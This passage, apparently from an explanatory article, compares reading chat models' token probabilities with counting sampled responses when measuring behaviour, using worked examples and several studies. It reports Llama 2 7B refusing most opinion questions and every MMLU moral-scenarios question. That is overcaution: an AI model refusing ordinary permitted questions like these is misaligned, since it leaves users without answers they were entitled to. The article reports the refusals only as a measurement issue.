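# Sampled responses or token probabilities: how to measure what a deployed chat model does

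## What is measured when a chat model's behaviour is counted?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to write one side of a conversation. Developers, academics and government institutes run evaluations to test how these models behave, for example whether they refuse a dangerous request or flatter a user who has a poor idea. The result is usually a rate, for example that the model endorsed the poor idea in 38% of cases.

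An evaluator can estimate how often a chat model shows a behaviour by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words, or by having it write many full responses and counting the ones that show the behaviour. The two methods can give quite different answers for the same model and the same question because of how a chat model produces text.

### How a chat model writes

Language models handle text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in everything written so far (the operator's instructions, the user's question, any part of the response that already exists) and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version with a temperature, T:

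P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the raw score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. At T = 1 the raw scores enter the formula unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at T = 1 have probabilities of 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 at T = 0.5.

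The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the response. One complete response generated this way is called a draw.

A token probability is the probability of one particular next token, given all the text before it. Its logarithm is called a log-probability, or logprob. A token probability describes what the model is likely to write, which need not match anything in the world. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked to flip a coin, the answer "Heads" had a probability of almost 1, and all ten flips collected came up heads.

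Two variations on the random pick matter for evaluations. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. It is also called temperature zero, although the formula is undefined there because it would divide by zero. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them. With p = 0.75, only the first two of the three tokens above can be drawn, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

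Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, because both extremes failed in their experiments with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable text produced text that repeated the same phrases. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get picked fairly often.

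With current models, the provider often determines the sampling settings. In its *Release Notes* for August 2025, Anthropic told customers of Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top-p, not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, neither setting has any effect on Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change. At least some OpenAI models also restrict temperature. The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message that a developer received after requesting a temperature of 0.1, indicating that the model accepts only the default of 1.

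### The behaviour rate

Because a chat model samples each token at random, the same prompt can produce a warning one time and an endorsement the next. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) criticises the common practice of examining responses one at a time, as if the process were deterministic. An evaluator wants to know the behaviour rate, which is the probability that a response to a given prompt shows the behaviour in question.

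Written out, for a prompt x:

behaviour rate = Σ P(y | x) × B(y), summed over all possible responses y

P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the response y. B(y) is 1 if that response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The judge is the person, rule or model that assigns this value.

The first factor can be calculated directly from the token probabilities. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a text as the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, times the probability that the text ends after its last token. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and a 0.7 chance of stopping after the third, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252.

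The same quantity goes by several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability of a query. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and call it the action likelihood. They define it as the summed probability of every sequence of tokens that expresses the same choice, so "Go for it", "This looks solid" and a vast number of longer answers all count as one behaviour, however different their wording.

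The rate also depends on the decoding settings, because temperature and top-p change P(y | x). An evaluator who wants to know what users encounter therefore has to test the deployed configuration, which is the model together with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling settings, reasoning mode, tools and filters that users get. Settings can differ even within one study. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models produce runaway responses, using greedy decoding for ten open-weight models and the providers' default random sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under greedy decoding a prompt has only one response, at least in principle, so its behaviour rate is either 0 or 1 and all the variation comes from the choice of prompts. Random sampling adds variation between responses to the same prompt, so the two sets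 of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Nobody can compute the sum directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and a judge would have to label each one. Re and colleagues set no limit on length, so the number of texts is infinite, and they call exact summation "generally infeasible". Outsiders who use a company's interface have even less information. At the time of Toney-Wails and Wails's study, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only along the response the model produced.

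The two measurement methods get around this obstacle differently. In the first, the evaluator shortens the sum by picking a few tokens or answer texts in advance and reading only their probabilities. In the second, the evaluator estimates the full sum from a random sample of responses. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, call these the logit view (a logit is a raw token score) and the sampling view.

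### The investment plan

Suppose a user describes a bad investment plan and asks whether it is sound. We want to measure whether the model endorses the plan. The example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic simple, allows only three possible first tokens in the response.

| First token | Probability | Share of continuations that endorse the plan | Contribution to the behaviour rate |
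|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 90% | 0.27 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 5% | 0.01 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.38 |

The behaviour rate is 0.38, which means that 38% of the responses this model could give to this user, weighted by probability, endorse the plan.

If the evaluator reads only the first token and compares "Yes" with "No", the model appears to favour the plan. "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.20, so "Yes" gets 60% of their combined probability. But in the text that users receive, the model endorses the plan well under half the time.

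Most of the gap comes from responses that begin with the token "It". They make up half of all responses, and the comparison of "Yes" with "No" leaves them out. One in five of them endorses the plan ("It looks like a strong opportunity"), and the rest do not ("It depends on how much you can afford to lose"). The remainder of the gap comes from responses whose first word does not match their conclusion. One in ten of the responses that start with "Yes" does not endorse the plan ("Yes, I can see the appeal, but..."), and one in twenty of the responses that start with "No" endorses it.

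Using the plain probability of "Yes", 0.30, instead of its 60% share does not fix this. It is closer to the behaviour rate of 0.38, but only by luck. If 60% of the "It" responses endorsed the plan instead of 20%, with the three first-token probabilities unchanged, the behaviour rate would rise to 0.58 and the 60% share would almost match it. If no "It" response endorsed the plan, the rate would be 0.28, and if all of them did, it would be 0.78. First-token probabilities cannot distinguish between these cases because the difference arises later in the text.

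The example also shows how decoding settings change the behaviour rate. Top-p sampling with p = 0.75 removes "No" and raises the rate to about 0.46, if the continuations keep their percentages. In practice they would shift too, because the same rule applies to every later token. Greedy decoding always starts with "It" and then follows a single path, so the user gets an endorsement either every time or never.

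### Counting draws

In a real evaluation nobody supplies the third column of the table. What the evaluator can do is send the same prompt K times, have the judge label each response, and report the share that endorses the plan. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the exercise the estimates average out at the true rate, here 0.38. Any single estimate will miss by some amount, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss:

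standard error = √( p(1 − p) / K )

where p is the behaviour rate. The formula follows from the general one that Re and colleagues give, in which the variance of the estimate is the average of the squared score minus the square of the average score, divided by K. A score that can only be 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the first term is p, the second is p², and the difference is p(1 − p). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report the standard error beside every score and gives the usual 95% confidence interval: the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In practice p is unknown and the evaluator puts the observed share in its place.

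For the investment plan, p(1 − p) is 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236. Ten responses give a standard error of about 0.15, and a hundred give about 0.05. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of K, the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many.

Ten draws give only a rough estimate. About two times in three, they will include three, four or five endorsements, which is reasonably close to the true rate. About 13% of the time, they will include six or more, and the evaluator will report a rate of 60% or higher, similar to the misleading first-token figure. With a hundred draws and an estimate of 0.38, the 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.47, well below 0.60.

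*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) follows the method of Scherrer and colleagues and draws ten responses for each wording of a moral dilemma, labelling each response as one action, the other, a refusal or an invalid answer. The standard error for one wording is at most about 0.16, which occurs when the rate is 0.5. The study uses three templates, each with the two actions in both orders, so it has 60 responses per dilemma, and the standard error for the average over the six versions is at most about 0.065. These standard errors do not account for the choice of prompts or the judge's mistakes. How to divide a budget between more draws and more prompts is a separate problem.

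A token probability can be computed exactly in one pass through the model, without a judge, but it is informative about the model's behaviour only if the chosen tokens track what the full responses go on to do. Counting sampled responses measures the behaviour itself, however each response opens or changes direction, but it requires K full responses per prompt and a judge who will sometimes be wrong, and the result has sampling error. Jones and colleagues faced this choice when they tested whether models would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. They could compute the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions in a single pass, but it might not reflect how likely the model was to give useful instructions in general. Repeated sampling came closer to what they wanted to measure but took far more compute, so they used the single-pass probability for most of their experiments.

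## How is behaviour read from token probabilities, and what does that gain?

The simplest way to read behaviour from token probabilities is to look at the probability of a single token. Other methods score whole answers, or use the probabilities of several ratings to calculate an average.

### First-token scoring

First-token scoring works on questions with labelled options. The evaluator lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends the prompt at the point where the letter should come. The evaluator keeps the probabilities of the option letters at that position, ignores the rest, and divides each by the sum of those kept, a step known as renormalisation:

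share of option a = P(a | x) / Σ P(b | x), summed over all option letters b

Suppose the prompt contains a description of the bad investment plan, a question about whether it is sound, and the options (A) yes, (B) no and (C) prefer not to answer. In this invented example, the model assigns the letters probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

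Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this method to put opinion polls to language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, but they treated refusals separately. They computed the refusal probability as a share of the total probability of all the letters, then excluded refusal when computing the shares of the other answers. In our example, the refusal probability is 0.20, and the remaining answers are 75% "yes" and 25% "no".

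Renormalisation hides the probability that falls outside the list, as it did with "It" in the earlier example. Here, half of all responses begin with some other token, such as "I" or "This". If the model declines to answer in all those responses, it refuses 60% of the time, but the renormalised share for refusal is 20%. The shares would also be the same if the letters had probabilities of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, although the model would then almost never answer with a letter. An evaluator can expose this problem by reporting the letters' total probability next to the shares. When a provider returns only the most likely tokens, some letters may be missing from the list. Toney-Wails and Wails put all the unlisted probability into one extra token called "other", so that the total still came to 1.

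The answer may also come after the first token. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model to rate research articles from one to four stars. They give the token probabilities for one response, "Score: 3*". At the first position, the word "Score" had a probability of about 77% and the digit "3" had 0.06%. No other digit was among the five tokens that OpenAI returned, so renormalising over the digits would have turned 0.06% into 100%. Thelwall and Yang instead searched the response for the score and found it at the fourth token, where "3" had 99.7% and "2" had 0.3%.

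The rest of a response can also depart from its opening, as in the investment example. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions.

### Sequence scoring

Sequence scoring needs no letters. The evaluator supplies the full text of each possible answer, and the model computes its probability token by token without generating anything. Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum:

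log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. A common fix is to divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens. The sum and the average can favour different answers. Suppose the evaluator asks for a verdict on the investment plan and scores two answers. Each word is one token, and the probabilities are invented.

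| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too risky" | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.150 | −1.90 | −0.95 |
| "A good way to invest" | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.117 | −2.15 | −0.43 |

The summed score favours "Too risky", but the average favours "A good way to invest". After "A good", the remaining words are easy to predict, so they raise the average.

The summed score gives the probability that a response sampled at temperature 1 starts with exactly that text. The average is not the probability of any event, so an evaluator cannot read it as a behaviour rate. The average became standard because it picked the right answer more often on benchmarks, according to Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) in *Surface Form Competition*. They suggest that models may put slightly too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, which would penalise long answers.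 They also suggest that the number of tokens may be a rough measure of how rare a text is in general, so dividing by it partly corrects for rarity.

Evaluators often renormalise sequence scores too. In *JET*, a system for choosing among supplied answers, Ding (2026) gives the example of two answers whose probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25. If the evaluator adds a third answer with a probability of 0.02, the first drops from 0.75 to 0.60, although the model has not changed. Ding also warns that the wording and length of the answers affect the result.

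### Several wordings of one answer

A language model distributes its probability over every possible text, including all the ways to phrase the same idea, whereas a person taking a multiple-choice test chooses only among the listed ideas. Different phrasings of an idea therefore compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub". Because "bathtub" is not on the list, its probability is not counted, and "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath".

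Their remedy is to compare each answer with how likely it is in general:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text that fits the task but leaves out the question, such as "the answer is:". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000002 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0002. "Puddle" is five times as likely as "whirlpool bath" after the question, but dividing each word's first probability by its second gives "whirlpool bath" the higher corrected score, 100 compared with 5.

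Holtzman and colleagues tested the scoring rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, with 16 sets of questions. For the largest GPT-3, the correction was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets. No rule was best on every set, as accuracy on three of them shows.

| Benchmark | Summed | Averaged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
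| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

On HellaSwag, the choice of rule changes the result by almost 24 percentage points. Benchmark users can check which rule works best against an answer key, but a survey of a model's opinions or behaviour has none, so the evaluator has to defend the rule on other grounds. The corrected score is hard to defend as a measure of behaviour because it can give the top rank to an answer the model almost never writes.

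To test whether competition between wordings explained the errors, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions of COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects. In the normal direction, they scored each possible cause after "The bar closed because". In the reversed direction, they scored one fixed sentence, that the bar closed, after each possible cause. In the normal direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely although it means nearly the same. In the reversed direction, the fixed sentence scored about −12 after either cause. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. With summed scores, reversal helped four of the eight models and hurt three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

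*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted texts cannot change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With 0.50 on the first option, 0.30 on the second, 0.05 on a third and 0.15 on unlisted texts, the second could rise to at most 0.45. The first option would still win, but its true rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on what the unlisted texts mean.

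### Expected scores

Many evaluations ask for a rating, for example how strongly a response supports a plan on a scale from 1 to 5. The expected score weights every rating by its probability:

expected score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over the ratings s

Thelwall and Yang give an example with star ratings for research articles. Four stars has a probability of 0.3, and three and two stars have 0.1 each. One star is missing from the returned list and gets zero. These probabilities add up to 0.5, so the renormalised probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4. Recording only the most likely rating would have given 4.

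If the other half of the probability all stood for one-star ratings in some other format, the score would be 2.2, and if it all stood for four-star ratings, the score would be 3.7. In the response that began with "Score", the ratings held almost all the probability, so renormalisation made no practical difference, and the expected score was 2.997. Thelwall and Yang ignored ratings written as words, such as "three", because they were rare.

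An average also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. It can hide disagreement between responses too. A model that always gives 3 and a model that gives 1 half the time and 5 the other half have the same expected score, but their users receive very different advice. Publishing the whole distribution avoids this.

Expected scores are still used. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had language models rate the acceptability of general statements such as "Lions have manes". Each model wrote one whole number per statement, and the study compared these numbers with expected ratings.

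### Where the practice came from

The first large language models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Reading the probabilities of the answer options instead gives the evaluator a usable answer every time. Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in 2020, used averaged log-probabilities as their standard method for scoring multiple-choice tasks.

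Multiple-choice benchmarks suited this approach because they already supplied the options. The best known is MMLU, a collection of exam questions that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers later used the same format to measure opinions. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, and compared nine models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues for the prompting method, and Perez and colleagues (2022) for the earlier finding that models express views typical of the political left in contexts such as gun rights. Some of the nine models were base models, and others had been trained further on human feedback. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the latter, assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden.

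In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from international surveys to a chat model from Anthropic. They compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. By default, the model's probabilities were closest to the answers of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

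They also print some of the model's written answers, which show how much the model can add after the answer letter. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model picked "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgements. First-token scoring records this response as an opinion. This was less of a concern with base models, because the evaluator wanted the distribution over continuations and no user was asking for advice.

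### What token probabilities gain

The most obvious gain is that less computation is needed, since first-token scoring takes only one pass per question. Sequence scoring has to process every answer, but it can process the question once and reuse that work for each answer. In Ding's tests on 541 questions, this reuse and a change in memory management made scoring about 2.2 times as fast, with identical results. A model with 27 billion parameters then answered all 14,042 MMLU test questions in an hour and 46 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and got 85% right. The timing comes from a single run by the system's own developer.

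Token probabilities also have no sampling noise, so the evaluator doesn't need repeated draws, but small numerical differences between machines can still change the results. When Ding ran another model with two different software interfaces on the same type of graphics card, 328 of the 14,042 answers changed, although overall accuracy stayed at about 82.6%. Commercial services can vary more. Thelwall and Yang sent one article to ChatGPT five times. Four of the responses were identical, but the probability of a three-star rating was 82% in two of them and 92% in the other two. An evaluator who relies on a commercial service should therefore repeat at least some calls.

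The evaluator does not need a judge either, although some of the difficulty of judging moves into the choice of options.

Finally, probabilities show changes that are too small to alter the answer. If a new system prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.74, greedy decoding gives "yes" both times. Sampling 100 answers with each prompt would not reliably detect the change either, because the standard error of the difference would also be about 0.06. Probabilities can also reveal an option that the model seldom picks. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas about 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Fifty sampled answers would not include that option about half the time.

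Thelwall and Yang tested these advantages in rating research quality. Earlier work had found that the average of several ChatGPT ratings tracks research quality better than a single rating, and they tested whether token probabilities could improve on this average or make it cheaper to obtain. They gave the model only the titles and abstracts of 96,800 articles from the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research. The assessors had destroyed the ratings of individual articles, so the study compared the model's scores with the average rating of each article's department.

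Thelwall and Yang compared expected scores from a short prompt with ratings from a standard prompt, which let the model discuss the article first. They queried the model five times per article. The expected scores correlated best with the departmental averages in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. The improvement was small, and in the arts and humanities the expected scores correlated best in only three of ten fields.

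The improvement came from using the probabilities of the less likely ratings, not from the short prompt. When Thelwall and Yang kept that prompt but used only the most likely rating, the results were worse than with the standard prompt. Because the short responses also cost less, they recommend averaging five expected scores. They did not test whether a hundred longer responses per article would do even better.

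In another condition, the model wrote a percentage for each of the four ratings, but these could not replace token probabilities. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the responses gave the same percentages, 10, 20, 40 and 30, whatever the article. When asked to rate those articles, the model gave three stars more than 90% of the time, not the 40% it had written. The written percentages also correlated much less with the departmental averages than ordinary ratings did.

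### Hu and Levy's case for direct measurement

The best-known argument for reading probabilities comes from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) responded to studies in which researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and concluded from poor answers that the models lacked knowledge of the language. Such a question tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can report on a sentence when asked.

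The alternative is to measure the sentence itself. To find out whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Hu and Levy compared this direct method with three kinds of prompt that asked about the sentence. They used six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in four experiments:

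- **Predicting a word.** The models had to complete 384 simple factual sentences and 222 sentences from recent news articles.
- **Choosing between two words.** In 395 pairs, one ending was plausible and the other was not, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
- **Judging one sentence.** The prompts asked whether a sentence such as "Every child have studied" was good English. The direct method compared its probability with that of the correct version.
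- **Comparing two sentences.** The prompts showed both versions and asked which was better. This experiment and the previous one used the same 735 sentence pairs.

The direct method gave the best results except in a few cases in the first two experiments. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences than when they asked about one alone. Hu and Levy also compared the two methods on individual items and found that their results correlated less as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompt became less direct.

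They conclude that a poor answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They propose that the probabilities of sentences reflect a model's competence and that its responses to prompts are its performance. They contrast this with the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person, it would not correct its errors if it had more time.

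Hu and Levy compared the probability a model gives a sentence with the probability it gives an answer about that sentence. When they asked a model whether a sentence was good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of letting it write a response. This is first-token scoring, and it did worse than sentence probability. The experiments did not test whether token probabilities are better than written answers, though the paper's title is easy to misread as claiming that they are.

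The argument covers questions about what a model has learned from text, such as grammar, the plausibility of events or the likely next word. It does not extend to how often a chat model endorses a bad investment plan, because there the evaluator wants to know about the response itself. Hu and Levy say that prompting is useful for some purposes, including open-ended responses. They tested no chat models, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them at the time. They also put no worked examples in the prompts, and such examples might have narrowed the gap.

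## Do token probabilities predict what a chat model writes?

Hu and Levy's experiments leave open whether token probabilities match the responses that chat models write. Three studies from early 2024 used multiple-choice questions to test whether the option letter with the highest probability matched the answer in the model's written response. The two differed on about 7% to about 66% of the questions, depending on the chat model and the prompt.

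### First tokens against written answers

*My Answer is C* tested six chat models, three from the French company Mistral and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The questions came from MMLU, where every question has a correct answer, and from the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had adapted, cut down to 414 questions about public issues. The researchers asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the results.

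The study recorded two answers per question. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability at the first position. The opinion questions included "Refused" as an option. For the text answer, the model wrote a response under greedy decoding, and a classifier matched it to an option. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ.

One question was how much the model worries about becoming the victim of a terrorist attack. The most likely letter was C, "Worry a lot", so first-token scoring records the answer as C, but the model wrote "Sure!" and then chose A, "Worry a little".

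On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The results on MMLU were similar:

| Model | Accuracy of first-token answers | Accuracy of written answers | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 15.1% |
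| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 9.0% |

First-token scoring gave every model a lower score than its written answers earned. These accuracy scores don't show most of the disagreement between the two methods. Llama 2 7B's first-token and written answers differed on more than half of the questions, yet its two scores are only about six percentage points apart. Many of the mismatches must have been between two wrong answers, or have cancelled out because each method produced some correct answers where the other didn't. Such mismatches may be tolerable in an exam score, but a survey of opinions or behaviour has no wrong answers, so each mismatch changes what the evaluator records.

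Because the main results used greedy decoding, random sampling cannot explain the mismatches. If the most likely first token is an option letter, greedy decoding and first-token scoring both pick it. Apart from classifier errors, mismatches therefore occur only when the response opens with something other than an option letter or later departs from the letter it opened with. The study isolates this gap between the first token and the full text, but does not test whether a probability of 0.70 for option A means that 70% of sampled responses choose A. In a smaller test at temperatures up to 0.9, reported in an appendix, mismatches and refusals became less common as the temperature rose. The greedy results may therefore somewhat overstate the gap users would see.

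### Refusals and instructions

Refusals caused many of the mismatches on the opinion questions. Llama 2 7B refused most often, at 51.4%, while the 70B model refused less than 10% of the time. These rates include responses in which the model chose the "Refused" option and those in which it declined in its own words, for example by opening with "I don't have personal opinions". Santurkar and colleagues had reported low refusal rates for the models they tested, but their first-token method counts only the "Refused" option.

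Llama 2 7B also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, which asks whether an action is clearly wrong. Its written answers therefore failed the whole category, although first-token scoring still gave it credit for the letters it ranked highest. Those letters would be more informative for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can tell right from wrong, but the written answers show what a user would receive.

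Refusals were not the only cause, so the researchers also tested whether stricter instructions would close the gap. They used four versions:

- **Low constraint.** The model had to select one of the listed options.
- **Medium constraint.** It also had to give only a single letter.
- **High constraint.** It had to start its answer with a single letter.
- **Example.** The prompt showed a dummy question with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and so on, followed by "Answer: C".

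For five of the six models, the mismatch rate fell as the constraint rose from low to high, but mismatches remained even with instructions to begin with a letter.

In five of the six models, the example produced more mismatches than the high constraint did. Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high constraint. The researchers had shuffled the options, so C stood for a different opinion each time, and the model was evidently copying the letter from the example. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token and the written answers shifted towards A and B, so the wording of the prompt affected written answers too.

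The study also used entropy to measure how much the answers to each opinion question varied across the ten orderings. Entropy is zero when the answer is the same every time. For Llama 2 7B under the low constraint, it was 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written answers. Written answers were more consistent in all the models except Mixtral. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses every time has an entropy of zero.

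### Where the letter appears

These tests may have looked for the letter in the wrong place. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined this possibility on MMLU. It added Google's Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%. Gemma's first-token answers were right 30.2% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but its written answers were right 50.8% of the time.

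Gemma usually began its response with "Answer:" before giving the letter. The Llama 2 models always began with a token that stands for a space. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. When they altered the questions, the answers read this way were slightly more stable than those read from the first token, but still less stable than the written answers. So the position of the letter explains only part of the problem.

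They also tried correcting the probabilities with PriDe, a method that estimates how strongly a model prefers certain letters regardless of content and removes that preference. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, whose mismatch rates were above 50%, the written answers still depended less on the order of the options than the corrected first-token answers did. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose mismatch rate was 10.2%, the written and uncorrected first-token answers were about equally robust. Misspelling or reordering words in the questions also affected the written answers less than the first-token answers in the other models, but made little difference between the two for Mistral.

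Wang and colleagues report 43.1% accuracy for Llama 2 7B's written answers, while *My Answer is C* reports 41.0%. Both papers report a first-token accuracy of 34.9%. Extracting answers from text evidently introduces some uncertainty, here about two percentage points, but this is smaller than the six- to eight-point gap between written and first-token accuracy.

### How the prompt changes agreement

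An evaluator can also end the prompt with words that make an answer letter the natural continuation. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) ended their first-token prompt with "The correct answer is". For sequence scoring, they ended the prompt with "The correct answer is option" and compared the probabilities of the full options. They then let the models respond freely and calculated how often each method picked the same option as the written response.

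The benchmarks were MMLU; TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit false answers; and Belebele, a reading comprehension test in many languages. In each cell below, the first figure is the written answers' agreement with first-token answers, and the second is their agreement with sequence scoring.

| Chat model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.4% / 53.9% | 82.9% / 26.4% | 81.6% / 63.8% |
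| Llama 2 13B | 76.2% / 67.0% | 76.0% / 28.3% | 84.3% / 69.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.5% / 71.6% | 78.1% / 59.5% | 93.4% / 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.2% / 56.1% | 47.9% / 32.5% | 83.3% / 70.7% |

Llama 2 7B's first-token and written answers agreed on 81.4% of the MMLU questions in this study, compared with 48.6% in *My Answer is C*. Mistral 7B's agreement was lower in this study, at 39.2%, than in *My Answer is C*, which tested two versions of the model and found agreement between 85% and 90%. Leading the model up to the letter was therefore not associated with higher agreement for both models. The studies also used different prompts for the written answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the added words. It does show that an agreement rate found with one prompt may not hold for another, even if the model is the same.

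Sequence scoring, which uses the probability of each option's whole text, did not help in most cases. On TruthfulQA, it agreed with the written answers of Llama 2 7B only 26.4% of the time. Accuracy scores again hid much of the disagreement. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B's first-token answers were right 41.3% of the time and its written answers 40.0%, but the two differed on nearly a fifth of the questions.

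All three studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates should not be applied to current chat models. Llama 2 70B had much lower rates, which suggests that more capable models may be better at answering in the requested format. Later studies also compared probabilities with behaviour, but they measured different things and reached different results.

### Newer cases of close agreement

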